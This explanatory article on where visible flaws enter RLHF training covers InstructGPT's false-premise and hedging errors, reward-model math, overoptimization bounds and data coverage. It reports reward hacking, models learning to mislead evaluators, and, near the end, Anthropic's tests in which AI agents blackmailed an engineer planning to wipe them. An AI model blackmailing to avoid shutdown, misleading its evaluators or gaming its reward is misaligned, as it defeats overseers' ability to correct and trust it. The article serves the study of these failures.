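# Where easily visible flaws enter training on human feedback (RLHF)

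## Why can a flaw that raters would catch survive training on their judgments?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare outputs and say which is better, a second model learns to predict those judgments as a score, and further training pushes the first model toward outputs with high scores. Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games. It later became the main way to turn language models, which at first only continue a text, into assistants that follow instructions. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat among the systems developed with it.

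Training on human judgment does not always remove errors that people can notice without expertise, though one would expect it to be good at this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an early example from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from its language model GPT-3. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the largest of these models answered that there was no clear answer but many theories. Some experts, according to the response, believed that eating a sock helps the brain out of its altered state, and others thought it had to do with fueling the body after a demanding activity. The response ended by leaving the importance of eating socks to each individual.

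"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" shows a second mistake beside it. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, listed factors such as the ball's weight and density, and only then offered some likely outcomes. The paper notes that the pumpkin would probably explode. It uses hand-picked prompts for these examples and reports no rate for either mistake. The training worked overall, and raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time.

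Ouyang and colleagues suggested an explanation for each mistake but tested neither. They suspected that the model went along with false premises because few training prompts contained any, so raters hardly ever saw such questions and the model generalized poorly to them. They suspected that the hedging came partly from their own instructions, which told raters to reward epistemic humility. Raters may therefore have favored answers that hedge, and the model that predicts their judgments may have learned to do the same.

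The suspicion about false premises is less secure than it looks, because real users often ask questions that contain them. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses CREPE, a collection of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of those questions rest on a false presupposition. In InstructGPT's data, about an eighth of the customer prompts with human rankings were open questions. If the Reddit rate applied to these, a set of 33,000 prompts would have included very roughly a thousand false premises. The rate may well not carry over to OpenAI's early customers, but Ouyang and colleagues give no count.

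The paper's appendix also suggests a rival explanation. Raters labeling the training data were told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness. OpenAI reversed that order only for the final evaluations, whose instructions cover a problem much like the sock question. Under them, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should "refute the premise of the question" rather than call the matter unclear. A rater who put helpfulness first might have preferred an answer that accepted the premise of the sock question to one that bluntly corrected it. If so, the flaw came from the labels, and more such prompts, labeled the same way, would have made it worse.

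Later work offers only indirect evidence on this. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained multimodal models, which take images as well as text, to recognize false premises, and recognition improved markedly. So training can reduce the flaw, but this doesn't show that missing examples caused it in InstructGPT, because new training data can include clearer labels as well as new questions.

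### From prompts to a trained policy

RLHF begins with prompts. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers using OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models, and the raters wrote the rest. Raters also wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these. The resulting model served as the *reference model*, which later optimization starts from and has to stay close to. Any language model in training is called a *policy*. For each prompt $x$, it defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$.

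For each of about 33,000 prompts, OpenAI then sampled four to nine responses, mostly from models that had learned only from the example answers, and a rater ranked them. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ *comparisons*, each a judgment of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Four responses give six comparisons and nine give thirty-six. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons, which is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

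The *reward model* then turns the comparisons into a score. It is usually a language model whose output layer engineers have replaced, so that it reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. What connects the numbers to the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

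If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the probability to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. The formula therefore allows for disagreement among raters, and InstructGPT's raters disagreed in more than a quarter of cases. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability that the formula assigns to the raters' actual choices.

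Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of who is president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, so training raises its score relative to the first. But the comparison does not record whether the rater liked the correct name or the caution. If correct answers in the data also tend to be cautious, a reward model could come to favor hedging even if no rater meant to reward it. That is a third possible origin of the pumpkin answer, besides the instructions and the raters' reading of them.

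The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score changes no probability. If all the responses sampled for the sock question accept the premise, the rater can only rank bad answers against one another. OpenAI's interface encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, and the training procedure dropped ties. Raters also marked every output from 1 to 7, and could have given each of these a 1, but the reward model was trained only on the rankings. A rater can therefore find every answer absurd without the reward model learning from them to penalize the absurdity.

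Finally there is optimization. InstructGPT's policy produced responses to about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels, the reward model scored the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely. The raters take no part in this step. The reward model stands in for them, and it has to judge responses from a policy that keeps changing. Because it can be wrong, developers add a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

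$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over the policy's responses of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The constant $\beta$ is the *optimization strength*: the larger it is, the less the penalty weighs against the reward. (Ouyang and colleagues use the same letter for the inverse quantity, the weight of the penalty, which they set to 0.02.)

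This problem has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective. For each prompt the objective becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\big(\log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)\big)$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. Real training only approximates this solution, but it is a good guide to what the procedure aims at: the old probabilities, reweighted by the reward.

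In an invented example, the reference model accepts a false premise in 90% of responses and corrects it in the rest, and the reward model scores every correction one point higher. After reweighting with $\beta = 1$, the optimized policy still accepts the premise 77% of the time. With $\beta = 5$, the share falls to 6%. If the reward model scores both kinds of response alike, the share stays at 90% for any $\beta$. If it scores corrections half a point lower, $\beta = 5$ raises the share to 99%. The raters' opinion of the final policy's answers enters these calculations only through $r$.

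Practice in 2025 and 2026 differs from this recipe in several ways. Developers often let another AI model make the comparisons. Many also use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good response. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat rubrics as the basis of a family of reward designs. In the simplest version, which *RubricArmor* (2026) adopts, an AI verifier passes or fails a response on each criterion separately and all criteria have equal weight, so a response that meets six of eight criteria earns 0.75.

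Direct preference optimization, a third variant, drops the separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution above to write the reward as $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. It then uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit the policy to the raters' choices in a single training stage.

The old stages still remain in some form. Someone has to choose the prompts, and if a rubric has no criterion about false premises, the sock answer will keep its full reward, however obvious the problem is to a reader. An AI labeler can be wrong where a person would be right. A policy trained with direct preference optimization still has to generalize from a finite set of comparisons, and its generalization errors are harder to inspect because they are now in the policy itself.

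### What counts as an easily visible flaw

An *easily visible flaw* is one that an ordinary rater who saw the output would notice and mark down without special expertise or long checking. This applies even if no rater ever saw the output, so a flaw can be easily visible and still be absent from every judgment in the training data. At every later step, an error is a departure from the *target reward*, the score that a careful rater would give the output if they saw it. The reward model estimates this score, and a visible flaw survives when training at some point stops tracking the target reward.

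The definition leaves out errors that people miss even when they look. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) gave evaluators three minutes to check an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to check a program. They found that RLHF barely improved correctness but raised the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right, from 46.7% to 70.2% on the passages (with a reward model trained on general user preferences) and from 29.6% to 47.9% on the programs.

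Some false premises are easy for raters to spot and others are not, which makes recent tests of how models handle them harder to interpret than they seem. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, built questions around some 13,000 claims from health, science and general knowledge. Models from 2025 that reason at length before answering failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered a single detail in questions about the day's news. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the altered details and Grok 4 flagged 59%. But an ordinary rater would have to look up such a detail to know it was wrong, and the same is true of many medical claims. A model that fails these questions may be making the kind of error that Wen and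 colleagues studied.

Sock-eating is a cleaner case. The nearest recent equivalent is a set of 100 nonsense questions that Arena, a platform for comparing language models, put to 88 model configurations in 2026. The questions use real terminology from software, finance, law, medicine and physics, so some of them, too, would get past a layperson. The share of answers that clearly pushed back ranged from 2% for GPT-4o mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Size does not explain the spread, since DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scored 13%, and extra reasoning lowered the scores of several model families. Arena concludes that developers can train this ability and that it does not simply come with scale. That seems right, though the graders were three AI models, including the top scorer. The comparison does not show which part of training made the difference, because Arena tested only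 finished models.

### Four stages

Casper and colleagues divide RLHF into three processes: collecting feedback, modeling the reward and optimizing the policy. A visible flaw can survive the first process either because raters never see an output that has it or because they see the output and approve it. Treating these cases separately gives four stages at which a flaw can get through.

1. **Sampling.** No rater judged the kind of prompt or response in which the flaw appears. The relevant property of the data is its *coverage*, meaning how well the prompts and responses that raters judged represent those that the finished model meets and produces. This is where Ouyang and colleagues placed the sock answer.
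2. **Labeling.** Raters saw the flaw, but their labels did not count against it, whether through haste, disagreement or instructions that pointed the other way. The hedging about the pumpkin would belong here if the authors guessed right.
3. **Reward modeling.** The labels counted against the flaw, but the reward model drew the wrong lesson from them and scores the flawed output too high.
4. **Optimization.** The reward model ranks the flawed output below a sound one, and the policy produces it anyway because training stopped short, as in the example with $\beta = 1$. Or optimization goes too far and finds outputs that the reward model overrates. *Overoptimization* is the name for pushing a policy so far toward a learned reward that its target reward falls.

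A flaw's *entry stage* is the first stage at which the training signal stops counting against it. Later stages may make the flaw more or less frequent, but the signal no longer works to remove it.

A common explanation of why RLHF succeeds on current models, the evaluator-advantage account, is that people can still reliably judge what those models produce. Casper and colleagues refer to the "relative ease of identifying 'good' behavior". If this were the whole explanation, RLHF should remove easily visible flaws more dependably than any others, whichever of the four stages they enter at.

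## How can the final error be divided among the stages?

Dividing training into four stages shows where a flaw can get through, but not how much each stage adds to the finished model's error. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) partly addresses this by proving an upper bound on the difference between the reward model's average score and the average target reward, both taken over the finished policy's responses. The bound is a product of three factors, which correspond roughly to different stages.

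### The three factors

Both rewards run from 0 to 1. Write $\hat r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score and $r^*(x,y)$ for the target reward. Users send prompts that follow a distribution $\rho$, and the finished policy $\pi$ answers them. The prompts that raters saw followed another distribution, $\rho_{\text{label}}$, and the responses to them came from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which in practice can be a mixture of several models. The inequality is

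$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\big]\Big| \;\le\; C_{\text{prompt}}\cdot C_{\text{pol}}\cdot\sqrt{L},$$

with

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_{\text{label}},\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big],\qquad C_{\text{prompt}}=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_{\text{label}}}\Big[\Big(\tfrac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}\Big)^2\Big]},\qquad C_{\text{pol}}=\sup_x\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\tfrac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2\Big]}.$$

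$L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the rated data. An error of 0.1 on every response would give $L=0.01$. The two coefficients compare how often something occurs in use with how often it occurred in the rated data. Each equals 1 when the frequencies agree and grows quickly when something rare in the rated data becomes common in use.

The left side is the average of the reward model's error $e$ over the prompts and responses that occur in use. We get the same average from the rated data if we multiply each error by a weight $w$, the frequency of its prompt and response in use divided by their frequency in the rated data. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of $w\cdot e$ is at most $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}\cdot\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[e^2]}$, and $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[e^2]}$ is $\sqrt{L}$. The weight is a ratio for the prompt times a ratio for the response, so taking the response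 ratio at its worst prompt bounds $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}$ by $C_{\text{prompt}}\cdot C_{\text{pol}}$.

$C_{\text{prompt}}$ belongs to the sampling stage. It grows when developers collect too few prompts of a kind that users send. $C_{\text{pol}}$ belongs mainly to optimization, since it measures how far training has moved the policy from the models whose responses the raters judged. Developers can lower it by moving the policy less, or at the sampling stage by asking raters to judge responses closer to those the policy ends up giving.

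The last factor, $\sqrt{L}$, covers labeling and reward modeling together, though simple algebra can separate them in principle. Suppose the raters' labels would leave even a perfectly fitted reward model off by 0.08 on a typical response, and imperfect fitting adds an unrelated error of 0.06. Then $L$ is the sum of the squared errors, $0.0064+0.0036=0.01$. If both errors always pointed the same way, $L$ would be 0.0196, so even here the two stages' squared errors do not always add up to $L$.

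The inequality does not cover failures caused by optimization that stops short, as in the earlier example with $\beta=1$. In such a case, the reward model's scores could match the target reward exactly, so the left side would be zero even though the flaw remained.

Tang and colleagues prove the inequality as part of a larger result that also covers two technical errors. One comes from clipping, the common practice of capping extreme values in the KL penalty. The other comes from estimating an average on a finite number of prompts. They call it sampling error, but it is unrelated to the sampling stage. With 31,000 prompts and one response to each, their formula gives an upper bound of 0.02 on this error at 95% confidence, ignoring a multiplier that depends on the penalty. That is small compared with the error the three factors can produce.

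### A worked example

Suppose $L=0.01$. If users sent the same mix of prompts that raters saw, and the policy answered like the models that produced the rated responses, both coefficients would be 1 and the bound would be 0.10.

Now suppose questions with false premises make up 1% of the rated prompts and 10% of the prompts in use. They are then ten times as common in use as among the rated prompts, and all other prompts are 0.909 times as common. This gives $C_{\text{prompt}}=\sqrt{0.01\cdot 10^2+0.99\cdot 0.909^2}\approx 1.35$, and the bound rises to 0.13.

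Optimization then raises one style of response, say the noncommittal style of InstructGPT's answer about the pumpkin, from 2% of responses to 60% for every prompt. That style is now 30 times as frequent, and all others are 0.408 times as frequent. So $C_{\text{pol}}=\sqrt{0.02\cdot 30^2+0.98\cdot 0.408^2}\approx 4.26$, and the bound reaches about 0.57. A policy that the reward model scores at 0.90 on average might deserve only 0.33.

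How much of the 0.57 is due to each mismatch depends on the order of counting, because the factors multiply. If the prompt mismatch comes first, it adds 0.03 and the drift in style adds 0.44. If the drift comes first, it adds 0.33 and the prompt mismatch adds nearly 0.15. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the order no longer matters. By that measure, the drift accounts for 83% of the growth and the prompt mismatch for 17%. These are shares of the growth in a bound, however, and an actual flaw may not divide in the same way.

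The product is more useful for comparing remedies. Matching the rated prompts to the prompts in use would lower the bound only to 0.43. Cutting $L$ to a quarter would halve the bound, as would limiting the noncommittal style to 28% of responses.

### Why the bound is not a measurement

The figure of 0.57 is an upper bound, and the true gap depends on where the reward model's errors lie. If it scores every response 0.1 too high, the gap is 0.10 however far the policy drifts. If all its errors lie in the noncommittal style, it can overrate that style by 0.71 with the same $L$. The gap is then 0.014 among the rated responses and 0.42 in the final policy.

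The gap cannot reach the bound in this example, because the reward model would have to be wrong by about 5 points on noncommittal answers to false premises, and its scale runs only from 0 to 1. With errors limited to 1, the largest possible gap is about 0.44. Computing $C_{\text{pol}}$ from the worst prompt can loosen the bound further. If the style spread only on prompts without false premises, the bound would be 0.40 before being split into two coefficients, but the product would still be 0.57.

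A developer also cannot compute $L$, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, because it requires the target reward and raters supply only comparisons. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the undetermined constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model that scores all responses to a prompt 0.3 too high therefore ranks them correctly and leaves the exact solution for the optimized policy unchanged. Its squared error on that prompt is still 0.09, so harmless errors can make the bound large.

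The bound gives no guarantee for a type of prompt that raters never saw, because the ratio $\rho/\rho_{\text{label}}$ then has a zero in the denominator. Tang and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. Zhao argues that no proof could give a guarantee here, whatever the learner. Two sets of correct answers can agree on everything in the training data and be opposite on the missing type. The data are the same in both cases, so the learner produces the same model, and that model must be wrong in at least one of them. A model may still do well on the missing type, but the ratings can't guarantee it.

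Missing responses raise a similar problem. In theory it is milder, because a language model gives nearly every string some probability. But Zhao notes that the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small, and a developer who samples four to nine responses per prompt will hardly ever see an answer that occurs once in ten thousand samples.

Offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed record of past behavior, has a matching result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues that if the record leaves out choices the best policy makes, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that produced the record. RLHF differs somewhat because its policy keeps producing new responses during training. But only the reward model judges those responses, so they add nothing to the record of what raters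 prefer.

### Low error does not guarantee a good policy

The bound concerns how far the reward model misjudges the final policy. Developers care more about *regret*, the shortfall in target reward compared with the best policy available. Regret can be large even when the reward model has a small error on the rated data, and we can see why from the numbers already used.

Suppose careful raters give ordinary answers 0.6 and noncommittal ones 0.2. The reward model scores ordinary answers correctly but overrates noncommittal ones by 0.71, giving them 0.91. Noncommittal answers make up 2% of the rated responses, so $L=0.01$. Fewer than 4% of random pairs of rated responses compare one kind with the other, so the mistake barely shows up in a test on held-out comparisons. But the exact solution from the previous section multiplies the odds of the noncommittal style by $e^{\beta\cdot 0.31}$, and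 with $\beta=14$ its share rises from 2% to 60%. The average target reward falls from 0.59 to 0.36, whereas dropping the style would have raised it to 0.60. Regret grows from less than 0.01 to 0.24.

The same thing can happen with a smaller error. If the noncommittal style is a hundred times rarer among the rated responses, at 0.02%, and is overrated by the same amount, the measured error $L$ falls a hundredfold to 0.0001. Doubling the optimization strength to $\beta=29$ still brings the style to 60%, because the $\beta$ required grows only with the logarithm of the style's rarity. For any error above zero, one can construct rated data on which this happens.

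The three-factor bound reflects this. When the style starts at 0.02% instead of 2%, $\sqrt{L}$ is ten times smaller and $C_{\text{pol}}$ is ten times larger, at about 42, so the bound stays near 0.43. The usual penalty, the KL divergence from the reference model, rises much less than $C_{\text{pol}}$, from 1.7 to 4.4.

The reward model in this example ranks its two kinds of answer the wrong way round. A reward model that is right about most responses might seem safe. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study that case. They assume that the reward model's scores correlate positively with the target reward over the reference model's responses. They define *reward hacking* as optimization that leaves the policy with a lower target reward than the reference model had. Their theorem states how much improvement one can still count on:

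$$\frac{\Delta^*}{\sigma^*}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{\hat\Delta}{\hat\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-k^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\Delta^*$ is the change in average target reward from the reference model to the optimized policy, and $\hat\Delta$ is the change in the reward model's average score. The standard deviations of the two rewards over the reference model's responses are $\sigma^*$ and $\hat\sigma$, and $k$ is the correlation between the rewards. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures drift. If the prompts stay the same and the policy drifts equally on all of them, $\chi^2$ equals $C_{\text{pol}}^2-1$, which is 17.2 when a style goes from 2% to 60%.

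With a correlation of 0.9, the reward model's average score must then rise by more than 1.8 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement in target reward. With a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is about 0.6 standard deviations. Below the threshold, the policy may still have improved, but the theorem does not rule out a loss.

Laidlaw and colleagues observed such a loss in a language-model test that used a larger reward model as the target reward. Training on a smaller reward model without any penalty lowered the target reward from 16.4 to 9.2, even though the two models' scores had correlated on the reference model's responses. Based on their theorem, they recommend penalizing $\chi^2$ divergence instead of KL divergence, because $\chi^2$ rises more sharply when a rare response becomes common.

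### Entry stage and the counterfactual test

When several factors multiply to produce a flaw, more than one can be responsible for it, but sorting documented flaws requires assigning each to a single stage. This reference assigns each flaw to its entry stage, the first stage at which the training signal stops counting against it. "Entry stage" is a working definition made for this reference, not an established term.

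The natural alternative is a counterfactual test, which looks for the single correction that would have removed the flaw if everything else had stayed the same. The two methods often identify the same stage. If the sock answer survived only because raters saw no questions with false premises, the flaw entered at sampling, and adding such questions would have removed it.

They can also disagree. Zhao describes raters who often prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications. The reward model learns that length predicts preference, and optimization then produces padding that no user wants. The example in this table adds a second fault: hurried raters also chose, on balance, padded answers over equally complete concise ones. It assumes that the reference model pads 2% of its answers and that training uses $\beta=14$. The leads are invented, and the shares follow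 from the exact solution.

| Correction | Lead of a padded answer in the reward model's score | Padded answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 96% |
| Raters' labels corrected | 0.4 | 85% |
| Reward model no longer relies on length | 0.4 | 85% |
| Both of these | −0.2 | 0.1% |
| Only $\beta$ reduced, from 14 to 1 | 0.5 | 3% |

The padding enters at labeling, where the raters saw it and approved it. But correcting only the labels hardly helps, because the reward model's learned link between length and quality is enough to keep the padding in. Correcting only the reward model also fails, because the labeling errors are enough to keep it in. Weakening the optimization is the only single correction that works, so the counterfactual test assigns the flaw to optimization, the last stage.

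That verdict is true, but it is poor advice. Optimization at $\beta=1$ left the false premise uncorrected in 77% of answers, so a developer who followed the test would avoid one flaw by accepting another. The test can also identify more than one sufficient fix. Without the hurried raters, it would be enough to correct the reward model, to weaken optimization, or to have raters compare more padded answers with concise ones.

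Assigning the error to the entry stage makes the result depend on the order of the stages and ignores the size of each fault, so the hurried raters get all the blame here although the reward model's reliance on length did just as much damage. But a developer who has kept the prompts, the labels and the reward model's scores can look for the entry stage in those records, whereas a counterfactual test requires a new training run for each correction.

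## What happens on inputs that raters never saw?

The list of prompts is the simplest record to check when tracing where a flaw entered. It will always lack some kinds of prompt, because raters judge a sample that the developer collected before release, and users can then send the finished model anything.

InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from early customers trying out OpenAI's models, and Ouyang and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the data was in English. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of ChatGPT's users now write mainly in a language other than English. The most common of these languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, while Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have gained share fastest since 2023. If languages other than English made up 4% of rated prompts and 50% of prompts in use, and nothing else differed, the coefficient $C_{\text{prompt}}$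 from the previous section would be about 2.6. This is only an illustration, since it compares one product's training data with another product's users four years later.

Prompts collected for training also go out of date. Six months after signing up, ChatGPT users had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first four weeks, and they sent 50% more messages a day. A developer who collects prompts from newcomers will miss much of what the same people ask later and any use that the next model makes possible.

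In long conversations, a change in the policy's style also creates prompts that raters almost never saw, because the earlier turns are part of the prompt and the model wrote half of them. In the earlier example, optimization raises a noncommittal style from 2% of replies to 60%. If replies are independent, the share of conversations that open with three noncommittal replies rises from 8 in a million to 22 in a hundred, a 27,000-fold increase. Raters who worked with the old model would almost never have judged a fourth reply after three noncommittal ones.

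### The arithmetic of rare inputs

Suppose a type of prompt makes up a share $p$ of what users send, and raters saw $N$ prompts drawn independently from the same source. The probability that none of the $N$ was of this type is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN},$$

which falls below 5% once $pN$ exceeds $\ln 20 \approx 3$. If the type never appeared, we can therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only shares above about $3/N$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

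In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI when it made InstructGPT, cites about 50,000 comparisons and about 300,000 training episodes, each of which is one response to one prompt. The 50,000 seems to count labeled prompts rather than pairs, since 33,000 rankings of at least four responses contain about 200,000 pairs. With $N = 50{,}000$, a type of prompt that no rater saw could still make up 6 in every 100,000 prompts.

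That small share applies to a very large number of messages. People sent ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when it had more than 700 million weekly users, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). At the same number of messages per user, the total would be about 4.3 billion a day, and the unseen type could come up to about 260,000 times daily. To lower that ceiling to one message a day, raters would have to see some 13 billion prompts.

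The calculation assumes independent prompts, which makes the sample look more informative than it is. If 50,000 prompts came from 1,000 customers who each sent 50 similar ones, we would learn little more from them than from 1,000 independent prompts, and the unseen share could be as high as 0.3%. OpenAI limited this problem by taking at most 200 prompts from any one user.

Leike also notes that InstructGPT had six times as many training episodes, each a response that no person rated, as labeled prompts. Leike considered the number of episodes small enough for people to label them all by hand. Raters would then have seen what the policy wrote as it changed during training. But the episodes reused about 31,000 prompts, roughly ten times each, and $N$ in the rule of three is the number of prompts. If those prompts lacked a type of question, labeling all 300,000 responses would not have added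 it.

### What a model does with an unrated input

Inputs that raters never saw can lead to flaws, but they don't always. If the reward model has learned nothing that bears on the prompt, the policy keeps the reference model's habits, as in the first section's false-premise example. If those habits are good, the gap causes no visible flaw. Often the reward model has learned something useful anyway, because it is itself a language model and can, for example, apply what it learned about insults in English to insults in Spanish.

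Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT often followed instructions in languages other than English and answered questions about computer code, although both were a tiny part of its training data. It also sometimes replied in English to someone writing in another language, which any rater who spoke that language would have marked down at once. So its skill carried over to these inputs better than its habit of replying in the user's language, but these were individual examples and Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how often either happened.

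People deliberately exploit such gaps with jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals. The best-documented recent case, however, arose without a hostile user.

### Blackmail by AI agents

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested its own and other companies' models as agents, which act through tools such as an email account with little supervision. It placed them in fictional dilemmas where only a harmful act would serve the goal in their instructions. In one, a model told to serve American interests reads a company's email and learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe the model, with the chief executive's approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. Models from several developers blackmailed him. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported that the models "consistently chose harm over failure" in such setups, though they preferred ethical options where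 any existed, and concluded that current safety training did not reliably prevent such behavior. A rater who read the threat to Kyle would need no expertise to mark it down.

A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's account of the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*. They had considered three explanations: the training for helpful, honest and harmless behavior might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, the habit might have spread from training on other skills, or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the harmlessness training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats with a user in which the model had no tools.

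On this account, the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as a science-fiction AI would. This fits well with an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when researchers gave the AI in a similar scenario a name other than Claude. It still misbehaved frequently under its own name.

Kutasov and colleagues' case against the other two explanations is weaker. They argue that reinforcement learning cannot have been the source because a baseline model grew better aligned during it. But the run used only environments that target harmlessness. The result is fair evidence that this part of training did not teach blackmail, but it provides little evidence about training on other skills.

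The researchers then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of example transcripts and measured its average rate of misbehavior across scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes. The scenarios in the first three sets closely resembled the tests. In the advice set, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice.

| Added training examples | Size (tokens) | Misbehavior |
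|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, model also explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without a final rewrite of the answers | 3 million | 19% |

The missing situation was only part of the problem. The roughly 10,000 transcripts in the second row showed the model in almost exactly the test situation, declining the bait every time, but training on them reduced misbehavior by only a third. The content of the answers made a larger difference. The researchers got better answers by adding instructions to reason openly about ethics, then removing them before training. The advice set contained no agents in dilemmas, yet it worked as well as 28 times as much test-like data.

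A reinforcement learning experiment provides better evidence that coverage mattered. Kutasov and colleagues took chat environments in which users make harmful requests and added descriptions of tools the task never needed, along with longer and more varied background instructions. The model then improved faster on the agent tests, though the effect was small but significant. Because the range of settings changed while the requests stayed the same, the experiment is close to a proper test of coverage.

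Anthropic's reward model was also flawed. When the researchers used its scores to choose which transcripts to train on, the result was even worse than the 15% in the table. They believe the model was poorly calibrated on what good behavior looks like in such a setting. This would be expected if raters had judged almost nothing of the kind, so by the entry-stage rule the flaw still belongs to sampling. Adding new prompts alone would not have fixed the problem, because the old reward model would have given the policy bad scores to train on.

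Anthropic's repair went further. Leike, who later moved to Anthropic, lists its parts in *Alignment is not solved*: supervised examples, new prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for the reward model. He writes that agentic misalignment went "to essentially 0" starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. The drop shows that training could remove the flaw, but because all three parts changed at once, we can't tell which of them mattered. Taken with the smaller experiments, it makes a gap in the data the most likely cause, if the gap is a lack of any guidance on how a model should behave when it acts alone. A shortage of blackmail scenarios alone doesn't fit the table.

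Training on one type of input can fix a model's behavior on that type without changing it on others. The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored zero on the test, and credited a dataset in which fictional AI characters explain why they refuse. But the first zeros came from training on scenarios built like the test. Kutasov and colleagues write that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only production models trained this way. In situations far from those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaves much more often than Opus 4.5, a later model trained on the broader material.

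### Looking for failures before release

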